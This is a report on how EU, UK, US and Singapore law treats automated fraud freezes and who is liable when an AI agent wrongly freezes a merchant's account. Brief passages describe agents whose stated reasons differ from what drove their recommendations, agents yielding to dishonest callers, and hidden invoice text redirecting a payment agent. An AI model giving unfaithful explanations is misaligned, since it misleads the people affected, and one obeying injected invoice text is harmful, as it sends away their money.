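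In early 2026 the Commission counted about 165 million decisions that users had challenged through platforms' own complaint systems under the Act. Platforms had reversed about 30 percent of them. The figures cover all the large platforms and include removed posts and other restrictions as well as bans. Outside bodies overturn a larger share. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions had gone against the platform. But that includes cases users won by default because the platform had not supplied the content, so nobody had judged whether the original decision was right.

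The 30 and 75 percent figures don't measure how often platforms make wrong decisions. As with Bank of America's denied claims, innocent people may be more likely to appeal, and an outside body sees only the cases of people determined enough to go further. In an invented example, a platform bans a million accounts, and 5 percent of the bans are wrong. One in five wrongly banned users appeals, compared with one in fifty of the others. Reviewers accept 90 percent of the appeals from wrongly banned users and 5 percent of the others. About 34 percent of appeals therefore succeed, although only 5 percent of the bans were wrong.

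| | Wrongly banned | Rightly banned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeal | 10,000 | 19,000 | 29,000 |
| Win the appeal | 9,000 | 950 | 9,950 |

About 34 percent of appeals succeed, nearly seven times the true error rate of 5 percent. A platform that wanted to look more accurate could divide successful appeals by all bans and report an error rate of 1 percent. That is only a fifth of the true rate because it leaves out the 40,000 wrongly banned people who never appealed.

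The share of successful appeals can also fall because the appeals process gets worse. If the platform replaced its reviewers with software that rejected every appeal, the success rate would drop to zero while the same 50,000 people stayed banned. A low rate is therefore reassuring only if the appeals process overturns mistaken bans.

Meta could measure the error rate by having people review a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed. If they checked 1,000 bans and found 50 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 3.8 and 6.5 percent. The sample would need to leave out obvious fake accounts. According to McConnell, Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Many of those are probably fake, and including them would make the error rate look low however badly Meta treated real people. The reviewers should also ask the users for their side, as Michigan's agency eventually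 did.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. The Oversight Board says transparency reports should include the number of accounts disabled under each single-violation rule, the number disabled after a government request, and a breakdown by region and language, but its list omits the number of mistaken bans.

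## When human review counts in law: the SCHUFA ruling and later rules

Under EU data-protection law, a decision can count as automated even if a person signed it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided the leading case in December 2023. The case concerned credit scores, but it also matters to any operator in the EU whose agent recommends freezing accounts and whose analysts nearly always accept its recommendations.

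### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that estimates how likely people are to repay. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), she asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

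Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. When OQ's complaint reached a court in Wiesbaden, the judges saw a gap in this protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

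The CJEU closed the gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders refusing people with low scores in almost every case. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law allowed SCHUFA's scoring anyway.

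### An agent that recommends a freeze

Suppose the bicycle shop is in Germany and its owner trades in her own name. A payment company's agent investigates the weekend jump in sales and recommends a freeze, and an analyst approves it. Whether Article 22 applies depends on three things:

1. The decision must concern a person. The owner qualifies because she trades in her own name. If she had set up a limited company, a decision about the company's account would generally fall outside the GDPR, even though the freeze would stop the same income.
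2. The effect must be serious. A freeze that keeps her from paying her rent or her suppliers almost certainly qualifies, while a ten-minute hold on one payment probably does not.
3. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. That depends on what the analyst did.

The CJEU gave no percentage for "draws strongly". A high rate of agreement could not alone settle whether a bank's analysts draw strongly on an agent's output, because careful analysts also agree with an agent that is usually right. How often the analysts catch errors planted in that output would be much better evidence of real review than their signatures.

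Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An analyst who can freeze an account with a click but needs a manager's permission to release one has little authority in practice. The same is true of an analyst who sees the agent's summary but cannot open the payment records.

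The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to suspected fraud in April 2023, before the SCHUFA ruling. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts and argued that its risk team had reviewed the cases. The court treated the deactivations as automated decisions because Uber had not shown that the team's review was much more than symbolic.

SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas here the same company uses the agent and employs the analyst. The CJEU did not rule on a recommendation that stays inside one company. But if the analyst's approval is a formality, the company's final decision is itself automated, so the company gains little by arguing that the agent only recommended it.

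The ruling could also apply to vendors. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the producer of a score as well as on the lender. A vendor that builds its own fraud scores on people and sells them to many banks is much closer to SCHUFA's position than one that runs an agent on a bank's instructions. The latter normally just processes data for the bank, which remains responsible for the decision.

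The timing of the review also matters. If an agent freezes the owner's payouts on Friday night and an analyst first looks on Monday, no person took part in the decision to freeze them over the weekend. The later review may correct the mistake, but if the freeze's effect over the weekend was serious enough, the company needed one of Article 22's exceptions for it.

### The exceptions

Article 22 allows a fully automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

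A payment company's most natural argument is necessity. That argument is strong when the company must approve or decline a card payment within a second, because no person could review the payment in time. It is much weaker when the company closes an account after a three-day investigation, because an analyst could have made that decision. Consent is a poor basis for fraud control, since a fraudster could withdraw it.

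Operators sometimes cite recital 71 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage that mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring. The recital only describes what a law may authorise, so the operator must point to an EU or national law that authorises the decision and includes safeguards for the people affected. If the operator relies on a contract or consent instead, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

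The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, due to apply from 10 July 2027, is more specific. Banks and other firms it covers may use AI in their decisions, but a decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to tighten or relax the checks on one, will need "meaningful human intervention". The list does not include temporary freezes, though Article 22 may still apply to them. The AI system may use only data that the firm obtained through its customer checks, which could restrict an agent that searches the open web.

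In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. One change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. As of early December 2026, no amendment to Article 22 appears to have become law. A separate package that the EU adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act and two other regulations, but not the GDPR (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

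### The right to an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the ruling that covers explanations most fully. A mobile operator in Austria refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. According to the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and refused to say more, citing trade secrecy.

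The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog). According to the court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could use it. The judges suggested that a company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

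With an agent, the company can test that directly. Suppose it reruns the bicycle shop's case ten times unchanged, and the agent recommends a freeze nine times. It then removes the shop's recent change of bank account and reruns the case ten more times, and the agent recommends a freeze twice. The company can reasonably tell the owner that the change of account was a major reason for the recommendation. One rerun of each version would be much weaker evidence, because an agent's answer can vary from run to run.

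The agent's written reasons may not meet the standard, because Torres and colleagues found that the evidence an agent cites is not always what led to its recommendation. A company that copied those reasons into a letter could give the owner a fluent explanation of a procedure that the agent had not "actually applied".

Fraud teams have reason to withhold some details, since a fraudster who learned the exact threshold could stay under it. But a company that claims a trade secret cannot settle the matter itself and must take its claim to an authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises.

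Better human review can weaken the customer's position, because the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions under Article 22. If the analyst really made the decision, the owner can still ask for her personal data but may have no right to learn how the agent assessed her.

### When the bank has to keep the reason secret

Now suppose the payment company suspects the owner of moving stolen money and reports her to the financial intelligence unit, the national authority that receives such reports. EU anti-money-laundering law forbids the company to tell her about the report or any analysis that may lead to one. The purpose is to stop a suspect from hiding the money or destroying evidence. In the UK, a bank employee who tips off a customer can face up to two years in prison.

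This conflicts with the right to an explanation, and the law mostly favours secrecy. The GDPR lets EU or national law restrict people's rights if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of those rights intact. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive requires member states to restrict a customer's access to data where disclosure would obstruct work against money laundering. Neither SCHUFA nor Dun & Bradstreet involved money laundering, so neither ruling gives a customer a way around the restriction.

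The secrecy covers only part of the file. The company can ask the owner for invoices or confirm her registered address, as long as it doesn't reveal the report. If a thief had taken over her account, the company could tell her about the takeover but not about any report on the thief. A company that answers every question about a frozen account with "we cannot comment for legal reasons" is probably withholding more than the law requires.

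Agents create new ways to break the secrecy. An investigation agent may write "report recommended" in the case notes, and a customer-service agent may later read those notes to a caller who asks why her card has stopped working. Telling the second agent not to mention the report is weak protection, given how often agents gave in to dishonest callers in FraudBench. Storing the report where that agent has no access is safer. The agent also has to use the same wording for every frozen account, because if it is evasive only when there is a report, the customer could guess that one exists.

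The owner cannot correct a mistake that nobody is allowed to tell her about. If the agent has confused her with another trader of the same name, only the company's staff or an authority can find out. Data-protection authorities can demand any information they need from a company, so a complaint could lead to a check of records she will never see. But she would have to suspect a problem before complaining, and the authority would probably check the records long after the freeze. A careful analyst therefore matters more in these cases than in an ordinary fraud dispute, where the customer can supply the missing fact.

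The 2027 regulation will let customers obtain an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report. This rule may be hard to apply when the report and the decision rest on the same evidence. If the bank closes the shop's account because of the suspicion it reported, it can hardly explain the closure fully without revealing that suspicion.

### Fraud detection under the EU AI Act

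The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

An agent that flags a suspicious payment clearly fits the exception. If the agent also freezes the account, the exception arguably doesn't cover the freeze, since that goes beyond detection. This rarely changes the outcome, because the exception only removes systems from the credit category, and freezing a suspicious account isn't credit scoring. No other entry on the list covers a private bank's decision to freeze an account for fraud, so a bank could let an agent make the final decision without the agent becoming high-risk under the Act.

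A lender might use one agent to reject both loan applicants who seem fraudulent and those who seem unlikely to repay. The fraud exception would not cover the second task, which is a creditworthiness assessment. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission published draft guidelines in 2026 on which systems are high-risk. A final version could make the boundary clearer.

The list separately covers AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, with no exception for fraud. An agent that did the work of Michigan's MiDAS for a European benefits agency would very likely be high-risk. One that did the work of Bank of America's filter for a European bank probably would not, even though people wrongly accused by either could lose their rent money.

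Identity verification is mostly left off the high-risk list as well. The Act excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as software that compares a selfie with a passport photo. Searching a crowd for the faces of known fraudsters would be remote biometric identification, which is high-risk where it is allowed. Software meant to detect a customer's emotions during a video check is also high-risk.

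Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter than the AI Act about selfie checks, which can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk list. A face scan used to identify somebody is biometric data, one of the GDPR's special categories. If software refuses a customer an account based on that scan alone, the operator needs the customer's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. Otherwise, a person must be involved in the decision.

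Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be made aware of automation bias, which legislation rarely mentions by name. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

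None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to The National Law Review. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. A fraud agent that relies on an account's past activity is unlikely to breach this ban, but one that treated a customer as a criminal because of age and neighbourhood might.

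### The UK, the US and Singapore

Most of the rules elsewhere require an operator to control its system and leave it to decide where people are needed.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Person in each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Yes for serious decisions about people, unless an exception applies |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 | Generally no |
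| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force | Generally no, but available on request |
| US: guidance on model risk | In effect, but excludes AI agents | No |
| Singapore: AI risk guidelines | Apply in phases from October 2027 | No general requirement |

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. A company may now make most serious decisions automatically, without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision still counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, so if an analyst's approval is a formality, the company owes the customer all of those safeguards.

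The same Act created a simpler legal basis for using personal data to detect or prevent crime, which spares a company from weighing its interests against the customer's. But a company that relies on that basis cannot make a serious decision by automated means alone. A UK bank that wants its agent to freeze accounts without human review therefore needs a different legal basis and has to weigh those interests. Automated decisions that use biometric or other sensitive data also remain tightly restricted.

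The main US banking regulators replaced their model risk guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as risk-based, and the FDIC says in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that it expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

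The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker). It can therefore apply to only part of an investigation. If a large US bank used the two-stage design that Shuster and colleagues tested, the guidance would cover the conventional scoring model but not the agent, which is harder to test.

Banks still have to manage an agent's risks under the general expectations that apply to all their activities, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The regulators also plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of such AI. The US has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, but specific duties apply whether a person or an agent does the work, such as the duty under Regulation E to investigate disputed transfers.

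Singapore, by contrast, has included agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks with clear accountability. Institutions remain accountable for risks from AI they buy from others. The expectations on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and those on controls throughout a system's life follow in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

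The guidelines are meant to be proportionate, so a bank could justify reviewing freezes more closely than register lookups. According to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, the draft treated a system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight as factors in assessing its risk. MAS has also proposed a separate framework for how banks should authorise and record an agent's actions and refer them to a person.

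That flexibility matters because human review is expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a reader's letter in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The letter argues that banks should measure whether each human check reduces the risk it is meant to address, and should reserve human judgment for decisions such as suspected fraud rather than for assembling documents.

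## Who answers for a wrongly frozen merchant account

Older law on contracts, negligence and defective products mainly determines who compensates a merchant whose account was wrongly frozen. Rules on human review rarely settle the question. A hypothetical case shows how the older law might apply.

Pellwick Cycles Ltd, a bicycle shop in Leeds with six employees, takes card payments through a payment company. After a busy weekend, the payment company's GUI agent looks the shop up in the company register. It opens the entry for Pellwick Cycling Ltd, a different business that closed in 2023, and reports that the merchant no longer exists. An analyst approves the recommended freeze eight seconds after opening the case. The payment company stops £18,000 of payouts on Wednesday, and on Friday the shop cannot pay its staff. A week later, somebody compares the two company numbers and releases the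 money. By then the shop has spent £450 on an emergency loan and lost an order that would have earned it £1,000.

The payment company is the operator. It rents the agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. The shop's owner has dealt only with the payment company. Because the shop is a limited company, she generally cannot use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

### The contract and its freezing clause

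An AI system is not a legal person, so the shop has to claim against a human or a company. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out how existing English law applies to such claims. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group whose legal statements are not binding, although courts have cited earlier ones. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the main conclusion is that contracts will usually determine who is liable within an AI supply chain.

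The shop's only contract is with the operator, which promised to pay out card takings on fixed days. Unless the contract allowed the freeze, the operator broke that promise, whether a person or a program caused the mistake. The shop does not have to prove that anyone was careless or find out how the agent works.

The obstacle is the freezing clause that merchant agreements commonly include. If the clause lets the operator hold money when it "reasonably suspects" fraud, the operator has to defend its suspicion, which would be difficult here because the company number in the shop's contract did not match the one on the page the agent read. If the clause lets the operator hold money "at its sole discretion", the shop has a harder case, because English courts generally ask only whether a company used such a discretion honestly and rationally. An honest mix-up might pass that test, but a court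 might find it irrational to decide in eight seconds and ignore the company number.

Another clause may exclude lost profits, which would rule out the £1,000. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a court can disregard an unreasonable exclusion in an operator's standard terms.

Even a strong claim for £1,450 would hardly cover a lawyer's fees. The shop's best chance may be the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial firms without charging the customer and accepts complaints from small businesses.

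### The analyst's eight seconds

If its contract claim fails, the shop can try negligence, the law of careless harm. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on the UKJT statement, explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, meaning liable for its wrongs as an employer is for an employee's. But an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. The shop can therefore argue that the operator is liable for the analyst's hurried approval. If the agent had acted alone, the shop would have to show that the operator itself was careless, for example because it never had the agent compare company numbers.

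Either way, the shop has lost only money. English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. They are also unlikely to use negligence to give a business what its own contract denies it. This is probably the largest obstacle to a negligence claim against anyone in the case.

Causation should be easier to prove. The UKJT statement considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Anyone who has used a company register could foresee confusion between two similar names. The operator might still argue that it would have frozen the account anyway because of the jump in sales. The shop would then have to show what the agent would have recommended if it had used the right register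 entry. According to Whittaker, courts may sometimes ask instead whether a mistake "materially contributed" to the loss.

The shop could also sue the analyst personally, but it has little reason to, because the analyst has less money than the operator and the claim would meet the same objection about financial loss. The analyst is more likely to be fired than held liable.

### Air Canada's chatbot

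The operator might try to blame the agent. Air Canada tried something similar with its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, booking a flight after his grandmother died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly indicated that he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay, and he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and the airline as responsible for what appeared there. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

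The decision has limited authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes it as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial. The decision does not bind English courts, although the UKJT takes a similar view in its statement of companies that present a chatbot as speaking for them.

Pellwick's case also differs from Moffatt's in who relied on the mistake. Moffatt read a false statement and spent money because of it, whereas the operator relied on the agent's report and the shop never saw it. The Moffatt decision helps the shop answer the excuse that "the agent did it", but it does not remove the objection that the shop's loss is purely financial.

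If the operator had told the shop's bank that the company no longer existed, the shop might have a claim for defamation. Whittaker notes that several common defences are unavailable for a statement that AI wrote entirely and nobody reviewed. A company must also show serious financial loss to bring such a claim.

### Reaching the vendor

The operator can try to recover from the vendor what it pays the shop, but their contract probably caps the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the operator pays the vendor £200,000 a year and the agent makes the same mistake with 400 merchants who lose £1,500 each, the losses total £600,000. Under such a cap, the operator bears £400,000 of that even if the vendor was entirely at fault. The cap is most likely to matter when one fault affects many merchants at once, as it can when every case goes through the same agent.

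The cap does not bind the shop, which never agreed to it. But the shop has no contract with the vendor, so it would have to sue in negligence. Whittaker expects developers of narrowly targeted applications to be more exposed to such claims than developers of general-purpose models. A fraud-investigation agent is narrowly targeted, and its vendor should know that some companies have similar names. The shop would still have to explain why a vendor it had never dealt with owed it a duty to prevent a financial loss.

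An American lawsuit over hiring software is testing another way to hold vendors liable. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* recounts that Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform and was rejected for all of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, instead of the employers, for discrimination. Federal law on job discrimination covers "any agent" of an employer, which here means a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf. In July 2024, a judge let part of the case continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. She read the complaint as alleging that Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

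The case is still at an early stage. In May 2025, the judge let other older applicants join the age-discrimination claim. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 she largely refused to dismiss Mobley's latest complaint. The law firm Duane Morris describes that ruling as mainly procedural. None of these rulings decides whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

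Mobley's theory would not help Pellwick much even in the US, because it relies on discrimination statutes that expressly cover agents. A shop frozen because of a careless lookup has no obvious equivalent statute to rely on. The theory is also open to question because a legal agent normally works under the control of whoever hired it, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang argues that the employer has enough control because it can audit the results, override them, switch off features or end the contract.

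Chang also distinguishes vendors that take part in a decision from those that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring. Under this distinction, an agent that copies a register entry resembles a database, while one that recommends a freeze resembles Workday's software. If more courts accept the distinction, vendors that sell recommendations will face more legal risk than those that sell lookups.

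### The model developer

The company that trained the model is the hardest to hold liable. It may not know of the operator or the shop. Freshfields reports the UKJT's view that developers of general-purpose models are usually unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Confusing two companies is a foreseeable error, but the developer could argue that the vendor and the operator should have tested the agent on similar names.

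The developer may have another defence in its usage rules, which often require a human to review high-stakes decisions made with the model, such as those about somebody's finances. If the operator let the agent freeze accounts without human review, the developer could argue that the operator broke the rules. The shop generally could not enforce those rules because it is not a party to them.

In Pellwick's case, an analyst approved the freeze, which may satisfy a rule that requires only "human review". The developer can then say the analyst should have caught the mistake. A rule that required the reviewer to have the source page and enough time to read it would protect merchants better, but a model developer has few ways to check whether an operator follows it.

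### Defective software in the EU

Product liability looks more promising at first, because the claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. A vendor or model developer can be liable as the manufacturer of the product or of a component, and an operator that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

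The Directive does not cover Pellwick's loss, however. It compensates only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the claimant does not use professionally.

Purely financial loss is not on the list, and lost income counts only when it results from one of the listed kinds of damage. Pellwick could not claim even if it were in Lyon, because the Directive protects only natural persons, not companies.

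An owner who traded in her own name would be in a slightly better position. If the freeze caused a medically recognised depression, she could claim for the illness and for income she lost because of it. She would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and it is uncertain whether a court would count a mistaken register lookup as a safety defect.

If her claim were plausible, a court could order the vendor to disclose its evidence, and would presume a defect if the vendor refused. The vendor could not use a contract to limit its liability to her. These rights would be valuable to any merchant whose account was frozen, but people who have lost only money do not get them. They can still bring whatever contract and negligence claims their national law allows.

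English law offers even less. According to Whittaker, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI inside physical products but is unlikely to cover software alone. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the Act.

### The senior manager's duty

If Pellwick's operator were a UK bank, one of its executives could also be held personally responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, must approve the people in a bank's most senior roles. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, as Linklaters' *FCA suggests applying Senior Managers Regime to e-money and payments firms* explains. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can take action against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

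In November 2026, the FCA confirmed that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when a third party supplies the AI (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs. The FCA also warned that a company may need a licence even if it calls itself a technology provider (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). It aimed that warning mainly at companies that offer consumers agents to manage their money, so it may not apply to a vendor of fraud checks.

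It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, considered this in a July 2026 review that the FCA's board commissioned. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) describes the review's scale of autonomy, on which people move from operating an AI system to collaborating with it, consulting it, approving its actions and finally only observing it. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that Mills found the regime effective in the first three modes. Pellwick's analyst was in the fourth, approving the system's actions.

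A parliamentary committee had asked the FCA to clarify by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers. On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice that cover governance and accountability, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that the examples shed little light on what the regulator expects. Even so, a manager who knew that analysts approved freezes in eight seconds but did nothing about it would find it hard to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

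This duty does little to help the shop, because the manager answers to the FCA and Pellwick would not receive the money from a fine. The operator may also fall outside the regime. In July 2023, EMA (2023), a trade body for e-money and payment companies, noted that such companies were generally not subject to it. The FCA has said it wants to extend the regime to them.

### When the agent clears a fraudster

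Now suppose the agent makes the opposite mistake. A fake bicycle shop opens an account with the operator, and the agent matches it to a respectable company with a similar name. The analyst clears the account, and a customer sends £2,000 by bank transfer for a bicycle that does not exist.

In the UK, the victim will usually get the money back from the payment firms. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes two routes. The customer's bank has to refund a payment that somebody else made without the customer's consent. If a fraudster tricked the customer into making the payment, a scheme that began in October 2024 requires reimbursement for consumers, charities and very small businesses. At the scheme's launch, the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. The operator, which holds the fake shop's account, would therefore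 owe £1,000.

In the US, Regulation E protects customers when a thief uses their login details to move money, but generally not when they send money to a scammer themselves. Some banks refund victims of certain scams anyway, and in 2023 the payment network Zelle began requiring banks to do so for some impostor scams. Many other victims bear the whole loss.

Both countries have chargebacks for card payments, so the contrast between them is sharpest for bank transfers.

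These rules affect how readily an operator freezes accounts. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the operator £50 and the merchant £1,450, and a missed £2,000 scam costs the operator £50 in staff time plus any refund it owes. The rule from the invented payment queue then gives these thresholds:

| Losses counted | Wrongful freeze | Missed scam | Freeze above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator that owes no refund | £50 | £50 | 50% |
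| Operator that refunds half | £50 | £1,050 | 5% |
| Operator that refunds half and compensates merchants | £1,500 | £1,050 | 59% |
| Everyone's losses | £1,500 | £2,050 | 42% |

An operator that refunds half of each scam but pays merchants nothing would freeze a shop with a 94 percent chance of being honest, which it would not do if it counted everyone's losses. The operator with no refund duty comes closer to the right threshold in this example, but only by luck, since it ignores both the victim's loss and the merchant's.

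This is a weak argument against reimbursing scam victims, because without a refund duty an operator has less reason to check who opens accounts with it. The problem is that UK law gives scam victims a clear right to a refund, while a wrongly frozen merchant has to overcome contract terms that the operator wrote. A right to compensation for merchants would reduce that imbalance. Because the sending bank bears half of the scam loss, fully compensating merchants could push the operator's threshold slightly too high, to 59 percent, but that is much closer to 42 percent than 5 percent is.

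Customers' own AI agents complicate the refund rules. RUSI describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays a fraudulent invoice because hidden text in it changes the bank details. The bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment by letting the agent settle invoices, so it isn't refundable as an unauthorised payment. The business might not qualify under the UK scam refund scheme either, because its definition of a scam requires deceiving "a consumer" and the fraudster deceived software. The business could therefore get nothing back.

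### Whether the reviewer becomes a scapegoat

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her account, blaming that person protects the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the attention went to the pilots' mistakes rather than to how automation had shaped their task.

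Pellwick's analyst fits the description well. The operator set a quota that allowed only seconds per case. The vendor designed a screen that showed the agent's conclusion but not the company number. The model developer's rules required a human reviewer, and all three companies can now point out that there was one. If the operator dismisses the analyst, the replacement will have the same screen and quota.

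The UK's senior managers regime for financial firms also sets minimum standards of behaviour for nearly all of a firm's employees, according to Linklaters. A bank analyst who approves cases without reading them might therefore have to answer to the regulator as well as to a manager.

One answer to this concern is to make the operator pay for every wrongful freeze, whoever made the mistake. On this view, there is no need for a separate theory of blame for reviewers. The operator chose the vendor, wrote the procedure and set the quota, so it can prevent more errors than the analyst can. The merchant would have to prove only that the freeze was wrong and what it cost. The operator would have a financial reason to give analysts more time, and it could negotiate a higher cap with its vendor or switch vendors.

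Operator liability would help merchants, but it has three weaknesses as a complete answer:

- Many merchants will not claim. If only one in ten did, a wrongful freeze would cost the operator £195 on average instead of £1,500, and its threshold would fall from 59 to 16 percent. Claims can also take a long time, as they did for the benefit claimants who sued over Michigan's fraud findings.
- The operator can compensate the merchant and still dismiss the analyst. Liability to outsiders does not settle who takes the blame inside the company.
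- Only the vendor or model developer may be able to repair the underlying fault. If their caps are low and operators have few alternatives, they may have little reason to do so.

The operator can remedy the first weakness fairly simply by compensating merchants whenever it discovers a mistaken freeze, without waiting for a claim. A fixed daily payment would be crude, but it would reach merchants who cannot afford a dispute.

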